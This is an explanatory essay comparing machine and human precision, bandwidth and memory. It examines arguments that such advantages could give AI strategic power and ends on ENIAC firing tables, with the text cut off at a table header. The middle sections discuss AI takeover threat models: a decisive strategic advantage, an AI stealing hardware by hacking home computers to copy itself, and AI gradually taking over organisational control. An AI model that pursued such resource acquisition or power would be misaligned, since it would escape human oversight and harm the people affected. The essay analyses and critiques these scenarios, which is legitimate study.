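# Machine advantages in arithmetic precision, bandwidth and memory, and their strategic significance

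## The three advantages and how large they are

A digital computer calculates more exactly than a person, moves information faster and retrieves what it has stored without loss. People have relied on the first advantage since the mechanical calculators of the seventeenth century, while the other two grew with electronics.

The differences matter for judging artificial intelligence because any of them can produce superhuman performance, meaning better results than the best humans achieve on the same task, by whatever method. A program may beat a champion because it reasons better, or because it never miscounts and has looked up the position in a table, and an observer may struggle to tell which. Some writers also argue that such advantages, on a large enough scale, become strategic capability, meaning the ability to change outcomes against opponents or across a society, beyond doing well at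 one task. The strength of that argument depends partly on the size of the advantages, which is hard to state because the usual figures for people and machines often count different things.

Arithmetic precision is the number of digits a system carries correctly through a calculation. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries per second. Memory covers working memory, which is what a mind or program can hold and use at one moment, and the much larger store it draws from.

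### Arithmetic precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, or binary digits, each a 0 or a 1. Most scientific software uses 64 bits. One bit holds the sign, and eleven record the number's size as a power of two, much as scientific notation uses a power of ten. The remaining 52 hold the digits themselves. The first binary digit of a number written this way is normally a 1, so the computer doesn't need to store it, and the precision is 53 binary digits. These distinguish 2⁵³ values, about 9 × 10¹⁵, which is equivalent to roughly 16 decimal digits. Programmers call these floating-point numbers because the point can move, which lets the same format represent the mass of an electron and the mass of a galaxy, each to about 16 digits.

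A computer rounds any number it cannot store exactly. One tenth repeats forever in binary, just as one third does in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest value it can represent. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 therefore gives 0.30000000000000004. Each rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 9 × 10¹⁵, which is negligible for a single operation.

Long calculations are different, and the classic explanation comes from a comparison of brains with computers by John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers. He was still writing *The Computer and the Brain* when he fell fatally ill, and the unfinished text was published in 1958. *Post-Human Mathematics* (Ruelle, 2013), an essay on what mathematics by machines might look like, draws on von Neumann's comparison.

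Von Neumann estimated the precision of nerve signals from the way nerves transmit quantities. A stronger stimulus makes a nerve fire more often, usually between 50 and 200 pulses per second, and the frequency of the pulses gives a usable but rough measure of the quantity. He concluded that nerve signals carry two or three decimal digits of precision, compared with ten or twelve in the computers of his day.

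Twelve digits are useful partly because rounding errors accumulate, even though engineers seldom know their data to more than three or four digits. These errors are mostly random and partly cancel, so after N operations the total error has grown by a factor of about √N, not N. A machine that performs one operation every 20 microseconds completes about 10¹⁰ operations in 48 hours. The error then grows by a factor of about 10⁵, which reduces twelve good digits to seven, and seven would still be plenty.

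Errors do the most damage when later steps of a calculation magnify them. If each step enlarges the existing error by only 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it a billion times, and twelve digits of accuracy shrink to three. At the same rate, going from twelve digits to today's sixteen allows only about 190 more steps before accuracy falls to three digits. Much of good numerical work consists of arranging the steps so that errors do not grow like this.

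Von Neumann was puzzled that the brain does very complicated work with only two or three digits of precision, since no computer he knew of could have functioned at that level. He concluded that the brain cannot be running long chains of arithmetic and must instead work in few steps, with many nerve cells active in parallel. The retina, for instance, reorganises the image that falls on it in three successive stages. He also thought the brain's rough code tolerated errors better than a computer's digits, because losing one pulse from a train of a hundred hardly changes the message, while one wrong digit can turn a number into nonsense.

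The machine's advantage in precision is enormous, but it matters only for tasks that need long chains of exact calculation, and a person with pencil and paper can work to as many digits as they have patience for. Artificial intelligence does not always use this precision. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its current Rubin processor at 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion on the four-bit numbers it offers for training neural networks. The designers gave up most of the digits to make this kind of work about a thousand times faster.

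### Bandwidth

Information is measured in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, which is slightly different from a binary digit in a computer's memory. Twenty well-chosen questions of this kind can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. A predictable answer carries less than one bit, and an answer that was certain in advance carries none. Much of the disagreement over human bandwidth comes from this dependence on predictability.

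Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from nearly a century of psychology, and some from competitive sports, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their simplest case is a typist who copies a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is two words a second, or about ten keystrokes at five characters to the word. It is tempting to take the number of keys on the keyboard and work out how many bits it takes to pick one of them. With 50 keys that would be between five and six bits per stroke. But English is highly predictable, and a reader who has seen the first half of a sentence can guess many of the letters that follow. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit once the reader takes that into account. Hence:

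2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The typist really does depend on the predictability. Given random letters to copy, expert typists slow down drastically.

Slow fingers might explain the typist's low rate, so the same paper looks at tasks in which finger speed doesn't matter. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or just under 12 per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled its order took in about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is about 5 bits per second. These rates, from the best performers in the world, are within a factor of two or so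 of the typist's.

Far more information comes in through the senses. Each eye has about six million cones, the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this, so the optic nerve carries perhaps 100 million bits per second. The senses take in roughly 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred million times the 10 that govern behaviour, and Zheng and Meister know of no good explanation for the gap.

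The figure of 10 bits per second holds up well as an order of magnitude, but the spread is wider than that single number suggests. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. For speech it lists 39, which Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured across 17 languages, although Zheng and Meister's own calculation for spoken English gives 13. That calculation uses the speed recommended for instructional narration, 160 words a minute, and again assumes one bit per character. At that speed, reaching 39 would take almost three bits per character. Ordinary talk may well be quicker than narration, which would account for part of the gap. The rest probably depends on how much predictability one subtracts. Speech is much less predictable if a listener may use only the sounds just before to guess the next one than if the listener may also use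 the whole sentence and its subject. Either choice is defensible, and a factor of three is small compared with a factor of a hundred million.

A more serious doubt is that the count leaves out some of what people do. Zheng and Meister treat a keystroke's force and exact timing as noise because they don't affect the text, and they exclude activities such as dancing, for which nobody can say what the correct output would be. According to Neith's article in Caltech's magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister also concedes that the tasks were mostly conscious ones. Unconscious processing could in principle be faster, though he knows of no case in which anyone has shown it. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as the rate at which people make deliberate choices that count towards a task.

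NVIDIA's specification sheet lists a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second between a Rubin processor and its own memory, and 3 terabytes per second over the link to neighbouring processors. These are about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹³ bits per second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives somewhat higher values for the same chip, 22 and 3.6 terabytes per second, but the difference is too small to affect any comparison with people.

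The link can carry more than two trillion times as many bits per second as the typist, but this ratio, though correct, is rather misleading. The chip's figure counts every binary digit the wire can carry, predictable or not, while the typist's is what remains after Shannon's discount for predictability. Correcting for this changes little, since her rate without the discount would be only 50 or 60 bits per second. The larger problem is that the link joins two parts of one computer, whereas typing joins a person to the world. It would be fairer to compare the typist with a program writing text for someone to read, and the chip's internal traffic with traffic inside the brain, where the brain does much better. Zheng and Meister put a single cortical neuron at about 10 bits per second, the same as the whole person, and the prefrontal cortex alone has about a billion neurons. That would make some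 10¹⁰ bits per second in one region, on a crude estimate that ignores how much the neurons repeat one another.

People are most limited, then, by how slowly they can share what they know. Two processors can exchange the contents of their memories in a fraction of a second, while two experts have to talk, at 13 or 39 bits per second, and never convey much of what they know.

Bandwidth differs from latency, which is the delay between sending a signal, or seeing an event, and the response to it. A box of hard disks sent by post has high bandwidth but a latency of two days. When a program wins a contest by reacting sooner than a human could, its advantage is low latency, and the contest may involve very little data.

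### Memory

Ruelle puts the limit of human short-term memory at about seven digits. When people cannot rehearse or group the material, the usual figure is nearer four items. How much an item holds depends on what the person knows. Anyone who recognises 1945 as a year can remember it as one item, while a small child has to remember four separate digits. Expertise consists partly in having larger items, so the limit restricts people less than the number suggests.

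Ruelle argues that human proofs are built from definitions and lemmas of a few lines each because people cannot keep anything longer in mind. A computer could work with a unit of 100,000 pages. If he is right, a small working memory not only slows people down but also shapes the kind of argument they look for, and it might put some proofs beyond their grasp even after a machine has found them.

A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is the nearest thing it has to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input may fill 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million for the company's model, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini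 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports the same size for a model Google launched in November 2026. Reading a million tokens aloud at narration speed would take more than three days without stopping.

A model may not be able to use everything that fits in its context window. Google claims a score of 95.2 per cent for its model on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. This is the developer's own figure on one kind of task, but it suggests that the models of 2026 can reason over long inputs as well as hold them.

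The comparison is much less certain for long-term storage, because nobody knows the capacity of a human brain to within a factor of a billion. In an early estimate, von Neumann assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells receives 14 impressions per second and that the brain never truly erases anything. Over a lifetime of 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Replacing his input figure with Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second gives 2 × 10¹⁰ bits over the same lifetime, about 2.5 gigabytes, for a person who never sleeps or forgets. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer produced an even lower estimate, about 10⁹ bits. Estimates that multiply the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by a few bits each fall between Landauer's figure and von Neumann's.

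These estimates differ by eleven powers of ten because they measure different things. Von Neumann estimated how much the brain's hardware might have to hold if it kept every signal. The low estimates cover what a person could take in or show that they remember. This ambiguity hardly arises with computers, because engineers build a known number of storage locations and count them all, whether or not they hold anything useful. One Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, about 2.3 × 10¹² bits. A rack of 72 has 20.7 terabytes, plus up to 54 more attached to its CPUs, and the owner can add as much disk storage as they are willing to pay for. A single Rubin processor therefore holds about two thousand times as much as a person by Landauer's estimate, and a hundred-millionth as much by von Neumann's.

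Computers' advantage over brains in fidelity is much better established than their advantage in capacity, which this evidence does not prove. A file can be read back bit for bit after years, while even the best human recall is not that exact. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. His drawings are intricate, but many of the buildings are wrong in detail. Even if he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second. The evidence for photographic memory in general is weak, and people who had it should be winning memory championships, but they are not. Computers do not retain everything exactly, though. A language model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights, and it recalls facts from them less reliably than a file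 would, somewhat as people do.

### Speed and copying

Two other strengths of computers nearly always accompany these three, so the effects of one are easily attributed to another. The first is raw speed, the number of operations per second. A nerve cell fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a Rubin processor completes 33 trillion exact multiplications or additions in the same time. Precision and memory don't require speed. A hand-cranked adding machine is precise but slow, and an archive has a vast memory but no speed. Speed produces sooner an answer that a slower worker would also have reached, whereas precision determines whether the answer at the end of a long calculation is right. One way to tell whether an advantage comes from speed is to give the slower side more time and see whether the gap closes. This is a simple form of equalised comparison, a contest in which the machine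 is held to human limits, or the human gets the machine's tool, to see what difference remains.

The weights of a trained network are a file, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a thousand copies the same day, while a thousand surgeons must each be trained for years. Copying derives from the advantages in bandwidth and memory, because it requires moving the file and storing it without corruption. Running more copies does not make a program more precise, and if the program misunderstands a problem, every copy will too.

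The main figures stand below, with bytes converted to bits.

| Quantity | People | Machines (2026) | What makes the comparison uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic precision | 2–3 decimal digits in nerve signals (von Neumann) | About 16 decimal digits in a 64-bit number | People with pencil and paper can carry more; AI chips often carry fewer |
| Bandwidth to others | About 10 bits/s in most tasks; 13 or 39 bits/s in speech (Zheng and Meister) | 2.4 × 10¹³ bits/s between processors (NVIDIA) | Human figures leave out predictable content; the machine figure is raw capacity |
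| Bandwidth within the system | About 1.6 × 10⁹ bits/s from the cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits/s between processor and memory (NVIDIA) | One is sensory input, the other traffic with a store |
| Working memory | About 7 digits (Ruelle), or about 4 separate items | About 1 million tokens (OpenAI, Anthropic, NDTV Profit) | A human item can stand for a great deal of knowledge |
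| Long-term storage | 10⁹ bits (Landauer) to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits (von Neumann) | 2.3 × 10¹² bits of memory per processor, disks not included (NVIDIA) | Human figures are inferences; machine figures count storage places |

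## The argument from better components to strategic power

Some of the best-known early comparisons of people with machines were made to divide work between them. In 1951, ten psychologists planning research for American air traffic control considered which jobs to leave to people. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), listed what they thought each side did better. Machines responded faster, applied force more smoothly, did routine work without getting bored, calculated better and could do several things at once. They were also better at short-term storage, because a machine, unlike a busy controller, can erase one set of figures completely before it takes in the next. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement and working out general rules from particular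 cases. The psychologists also counted long-term memory as a human strength, since people can recall a relevant fact years later, when they need it.

Several entries on the human side of the list have since become doubtful. The psychologists half expected this and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. But they wanted the list only for dividing up work. For example, if a machine was better than a controller at arithmetic, it would be assigned the arithmetic.

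J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, hoped that people and computers would work together more closely. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" and computers as "very fast and very accurate". In 1957 he had tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think. Once he needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems according to whether he could manage the clerical work, so a fast and accurate assistant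 would have changed which problems he took on, even if it contributed no ideas.

### Better components

The argument for strategic power goes further than these early comparisons and has three steps. Machines have better components than brains, better components make them better at tasks, and being better at tasks gives a machine, or whoever controls it, power over outcomes.

Measurements alone can show that machines have better components, and few people dispute the main measurements. Better components improve performance on a task only if the old ones were limiting it and the machine has a method that can use the new ones. Extra memory, for example, doesn't help a program that lacks a suitable method for the problem. Strategic power is harder to establish, because the tasks must also matter to other people, the lead must last long enough for someone to use it, and rivals must be unable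 to copy it or defend themselves.

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list of ten advantages. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: programs are easy to edit, are easy to copy, can share goals with their copies, can share memories, and can be given new modules for particular subjects, much as the human brain has special machinery for vision.

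Bostrom gives arithmetic precision far less weight in this list than speed, communication, memory and copying. He mentions it under reliability, where he expects that precise components might bring some efficiency gains.

He compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals per second with a microprocessor's two billion cycles per second, which is ten million times faster. Anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred sequential steps, which fits von Neumann's conclusion about the brain. A machine can quickly complete the long sequences of steps that many useful algorithms require.

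Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most. Suppose that any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The signal then has 5 milliseconds for each direction, and in that time it covers:

120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A spherical brain can therefore be at most 0.6 metres across, with a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet and more than a billion billion times the volume of the largest possible brain. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across. Light would travel 1,500 kilometres in the same 5 milliseconds, so Bostrom's figure corresponds to signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, close to what glass fibre allows.

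This example is about latency, not bandwidth. Its size limit for a brain is 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres, and a human brain takes up only about 1.3 litres. Many nerve fibres are much slower than 120 metres per second, however, so delay may matter in smaller brains too. A computer the size of a dwarf planet would be useful only for a problem large enough to use its capacity.

Bostrom's claim about working memory is more interesting, because it concerns what a mind could understand as well as how quickly. He suggests that a mind with a larger working memory than a person's might "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can only work through by laborious calculation. A doctor who prescribes two medicines can think about both together. Ten medicines make 45 pairs, so she has to check them against a table, and she may learn that the combination is dangerous without understanding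 why. A mind that could hold all ten at once might understand the danger as directly as she does with two.

Nobody has shown that this would happen. Bostrom himself says that comparing human working memory with a computer's RAM would be misleading. The million-token context windows of 2026 come closer to what he had in mind, but a program that reasons correctly over a long text may still be working through it laboriously, step by step.

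### From components to performance

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), published two years before Bostrom's book, gives a similar list and looks more closely at how much the hardware would improve performance. The benefit of speed is straightforward, since a mind that runs 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But engineers now increase computing power mainly by adding processors that work in parallel, and how much that helps depends on the task.

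Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit exactly. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 95 hours of that work can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish the parallel part in under six minutes. The remaining work still takes five hours, because each step has to wait for the previous one. The whole job now takes about 5.1 hours, so it runs about 20 times faster. A million processors would do hardly any better, since the speed-up can never exceed 20.

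The same formula applies to Licklider's working day. If a computer had instantly done the clerical work that took up 85 per cent of his time, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. A better computer would have added nothing, because to go any faster he would have had to speed up the remaining 15 per cent, which he spent thinking.

Sotala also gives the standard reply, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988. People who get a bigger computer usually give it a larger problem rather than solve the old one sooner, and the parallel part usually grows with the data while the serial part stays the same. If the thousand processors also have 100 hours, they can spend five on the serial part and the other 95 on 95,000 hours' worth of parallel work, which in all is about 950 times as much work as one processor could do in that time. Sotala infers that parallel hardware might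 give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more lines of thought and weigh more considerations, without necessarily reaching a given conclusion any sooner.

The distinction also matters for copying. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would be only slightly faster than one.

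Better methods can also contribute more than better components. Sotala cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, on which computers improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. One would expect hardware to matter most in a pure calculation like this, so a list of component advantages is a poor guide to how well a machine will do.

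### From performance to power

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general areas of thought. It could take the form of a mind that works much faster than ours, a large group of minds that work well together, or a mind of higher quality, able to do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice. He does not claim that a narrow advantage leads to power, and notes that bats already interpret sonar better than people and calculators do better arithmetic.

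At first, each of these would be good at different things. The fast mind would do best on long chains of reasoning, and the group on work that is easy to divide. Bostrom calls the tasks within a system's present abilities its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after inventing new tools or building other minds. He argues that all the forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others.

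Indirect reach allows an advantage in components to become an advantage in almost anything. A fast mind with no talent for politics could study politics or design a system that had that talent. The argument applies only to systems with indirect reach of their own, which a calculator lacks. People may use calculators to design better aircraft, but any resulting power belongs to them.

Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thinks the leading project's chance of gaining one depends heavily on how fast it moves. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, its competitors would probably still be at an earlier stage. If the same progress took decades, several projects would probably advance together. He also lists the tasks a system would have to excel at: improving its own intelligence,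 strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system good enough at improving itself could acquire the other skills. Calculation and recall might help with all of these tasks, but they do not by themselves amount to skill at any of them.

Sotala makes a related distinction between intelligence and what he calls optimisation power, an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals. Optimisation power also depends on allies and resources, and on the ability to get more of them. A digital mind might buy or steal hardware, for example. Sotala estimated that if it could hack as many home computers as the best malware authors of his day, it could run about 12,000 copies of itself, assuming home computers a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012. The estimate is crude, but it includes resources that a simple comparison of brains with chips leaves out.

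AI systems could also gain power more slowly, without any single system having a commanding lead. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies and governments handing over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper and more reliable than staff. People check the results carefully at first. After months without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save money, and eventually they let the AI control bank accounts and hire employees. Organisations that refuse fall behind their competitors. Small advantages in ordinary work could thus add up to a great deal of power, although Hendrycks presents this as a speculative story. The story also assumes that competitors can tell which systems perform better, and that laws or expensive failures do not interrupt the process.

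### Minds shaped by their limits

All these arguments treat human limits as shortcomings that a machine would lack. Some researchers think these limits also explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. If so, a mind without them would be different from a human mind as well as stronger.

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, begins with the gap between how much people think and how little they can communicate. He measures it with an "embodiment factor":

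embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

A desktop computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second and could send about 10⁹ bits per second, so its factor, the ratio of the two, was around 10. For a person, Lawrence gets a factor of about 10¹⁶ by dividing 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, by a communication rate of about 100 bits per second.

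The human figure is very rough because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Using Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second would raise it to 10¹⁷. For NVIDIA's Rubin processor, the factor is about 1 for 64-bit operations and about 1,500 for the four-bit operations used in AI. None of these choices comes close to removing the gap between people and machines.

Lawrence likens a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, which needs extraordinary control because so little of its power can reach the road. People cope by building detailed models of one another, so that a very small signal can mean a lot. In his example, a woman sits in silence after losing her mother. Her partner comes home and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows. The sound itself carries almost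 no information, and the couple supply the rest from what they know about each other.

If social understanding developed because people had such a narrow channel for communication, a machine with a wide one might never develop it, which would be a drawback of its greater bandwidth. Language models weaken this argument because they learned from text written by people who had to communicate through the narrow channel, so they may pick up some of the resulting habits without sharing the limit.

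*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains features of the human mind as responses to its limits. People get less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, so they need to learn from a few examples. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud. People are also limited to the computation that one brain can do, and they can't copy what they have learned into someone else's head. They rely on language and teaching, and they set up institutions such as companies and scientific journals to build on what individuals discover. Programs can often share what they have learned by copying their data directly, an advantage that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has stressed.

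Limited computation explains why people set subgoals. In the board game Go, a player often has about 200 legal moves, so there are 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible sequences of ten moves. If she decides to secure one corner, perhaps three moves at each turn are worth considering, which leaves 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 sequences. That is still more than she can examine, but she can rule out most of them from experience. The subgoal may cause her to miss a better move elsewhere, but she accepts this because she couldn't plan at all without it.

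Go programs can't examine every sequence either, but they can evaluate so many positions that they have less need for a subgoal. They may choose a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning much later. Experts who look for the purpose of such a move find nothing they recognise, which is why, according to Griffiths, the play can seem alien. The move may well be better than a human one, but its strangeness isn't evidence of deeper understanding, because a fairly ordinary method with enough computation can produce the same impression.

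Griffiths finds a similar contrast in the Rubik's cube. Computers have established that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers use around 50, because their method has to fit into human memory. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. A booklet can explain the whole method. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, although practical programs combine smaller tables with search because a complete table would need an entry for each of about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions.

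Machines would probably look less alien if they had to work under the same conditions as humans. Griffiths expects this where data is scarce or a program has to adapt quickly to individual users.

### Objections to the argument

Lawrence points out that engineers long ago built lathes and milling machines more exact than any human hand, and used them to make other, more precise tools. This resembles the self-improvement that worries Bostrom, but it ran into physical limits, and people stayed in charge. Lawrence expects intelligence to reach a limit as well, because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend, and extra computation soon stops helping. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more exact will extend the forecast by only about ten days.

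A defender of Bostrom could reply that a lathe doesn't decide what to make, while a general intelligence might choose its own projects. Ten days of extra foresight could also be enough in a conflict, where one side only needs to predict better than the other. Precise machine tools also made it possible to manufacture weapons in large numbers from interchangeable parts, and countries with the factories gained power over countries without them. The comparison with machine tools is a good argument against thinking that precision alone gives a machine power, but it doesn't show that precision is harmless when the machine's owners use it.

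In an article for the technology think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher examined what he calls the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", which supports two further claims. The first is that machines would design better machines in an accelerating cycle, which requires them to be better than people at the particular skills of designing intelligence. The second is that a machine with hostile goals would be disastrous. This requires it to be much more powerful than we are, since a hostile machine with ordinary human abilities would be no worse than a hostile person.

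Danaher thinks Sotala's advantages make a reasonably strong case, but not a sufficient one, because they also have to be advantages of the right kind. He also questions some of them, noting for example that copies of a program might not cooperate perfectly if some self-interest turned out to be useful to them. Bostrom's list of strategically important skills partly addresses the requirement for the right kind of advantage, but it still depends heavily on self-improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement, including Bostrom's defence of it, rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

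Human science gives some reason to doubt that more minds would bring proportionally more progress. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion counted important discoveries and concluded that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew, which would mean that the extra scientists added almost nothing. He blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a fraction of what others publish. Others thought that the easy discoveries had been made first. A physicist described how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had become dramatically harder within a few years of its discovery. The physicist also doubted that science would progress as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The count is weak evidence, because it was unpublished and rested on lists of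 what people regard as important. Machines that share memories might avoid the problem of reading everything, but they would face the harder experiments just as people do.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to transform the world, but his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a useful list of what could limit how much additional intelligence helps with a task. Cells take time to grow, and experiments take time to run. Some questions cannot be answered without data that nobody has, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for even a very intelligent machine to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change cause further delays, and nobody can get around the laws of physics.

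Amdahl's law shows how much such delays could matter. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and eight of those years are spent on trials that can't be sped up. A machine that did everything else instantly would save only two years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that some tasks can't be done much better than people already do them.

Amodei himself replies that many of these limits loosen with time. An intelligent system could design experiments that need no live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or help reform how trials work. He thinks powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Even on this optimistic view, much of the pace depends on limits outside the AI. Amodei assumes millions of copies of an AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but expects them to speed up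 medicine only about tenfold. Whether a tenfold speedup is enough for dominance depends on how long a lead lasts and on what competitors have.

### Equalised comparison as a test

These disagreements are hard to settle in general, but in a particular contest researchers can often find out which advantage was responsible by equalising the conditions. For instance, they can slow a program's reactions to human speed or let the human player consult the same database.

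A beginner who can consult a solving program needs no more than 20 moves to solve a Rubik's cube, even if she understands nothing about the solution. The machine's lead in the number of moves therefore came from search and storage. If a robot still finishes sooner than she does, the rest of its lead comes from faster motors. The program would probably need more moves if its search were limited and it could store only as many sequences as a person can memorise.

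The result depends on which limits the experimenter chooses. A program built to rely on a huge memory may perform badly without it, although its designers could perhaps have written another that did well with less. A fair contest also does not measure strategic importance. An army has no reason to slow its computers down to suit the enemy, so a lead that disappears under equal conditions can still win a battle. An impressive lead in a game may also change nothing outside the game. Each case, from ENIAC to the AI agents of 2026, therefore needs evidence about what happened outside the task as well as how much of the lead remained under equal conditions.

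## Numerical calculation: ENIAC, weather forecasts and the Patriot missile

During the Second World War, the US Army needed more arithmetic than it could find people to do. Some of its guns could fire a shell twenty miles or more, too far for a gunner to see the target and correct his aim by eye. He relied instead on a firing table, a booklet that listed the barrel angle for each distance, with corrections for wind, temperature and other conditions. The Army needed a separate table for each combination of weapon and ammunition (U.S. Army Ordnance Corps, *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, 1961), and new weapons kept arriving.

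### Firing tables

In a vacuum, a formula taught in school would give the range of a shell. Air resistance complicates the problem because it depends on the shell's speed, which the resistance keeps changing, and on air density, which falls with height. No formula gives the whole path. *Faster, Faster*, a chapter on ENIAC in the history *Reckoners*, describes how people worked it out by repeated arithmetic instead.

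Suppose a shell leaves the gun at 500 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. Its horizontal and vertical speeds are both 353.55 metres per second. Suppose also that a drag table gives a slowing of 40 metres per second every second at that speed. Each of the two speeds then loses 28.28 metres per second every second to the air, and the vertical one loses another 9.81 to gravity. A tenth of a second later:

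horizontal speed = 353.55 − 28.28 × 0.1 = 350.72 m/s

vertical speed = 353.55 − (28.28 + 9.81) × 0.1 = 349.74 m/s

The shell has also moved about 35 metres forward and 35 metres up. Its overall speed is now 495.3 metres per second, so the next step begins by looking up the drag for the new speed and height. A 60-second flight takes 600 such steps. In practice people used longer steps and more elaborate formulas, but each step still began from the result of the previous one, so a mistake near the start made every later result wrong.

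Most of the people who did this work were young women with some training in mathematics, and their job title was "computer". Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* collects their recollections. They worked at the University of Pennsylvania with desk calculators and large sheets of columned paper, and their supervisor taught them to calculate accurately to ten places. At one point about 100 of them worked in two shifts, with each shift continuing any trajectories the previous one had left unfinished.

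They also had a differential analyser, a machine that represented changing quantities by the turning of disks and shafts. It was much faster than a person, but its mechanical parts often failed towards the end of a long run, and the operators lost the calculation. In 1943 the Army agreed to pay for an electronic machine, ENIAC, which would use the same step-by-step arithmetic as the women. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), written by a member of the Army's ballistics laboratory, gives times for a 60-second trajectory. The last column multiplies these times by 2,000, the number of trajectories a table could require.

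| Method | One trajectory | 2,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
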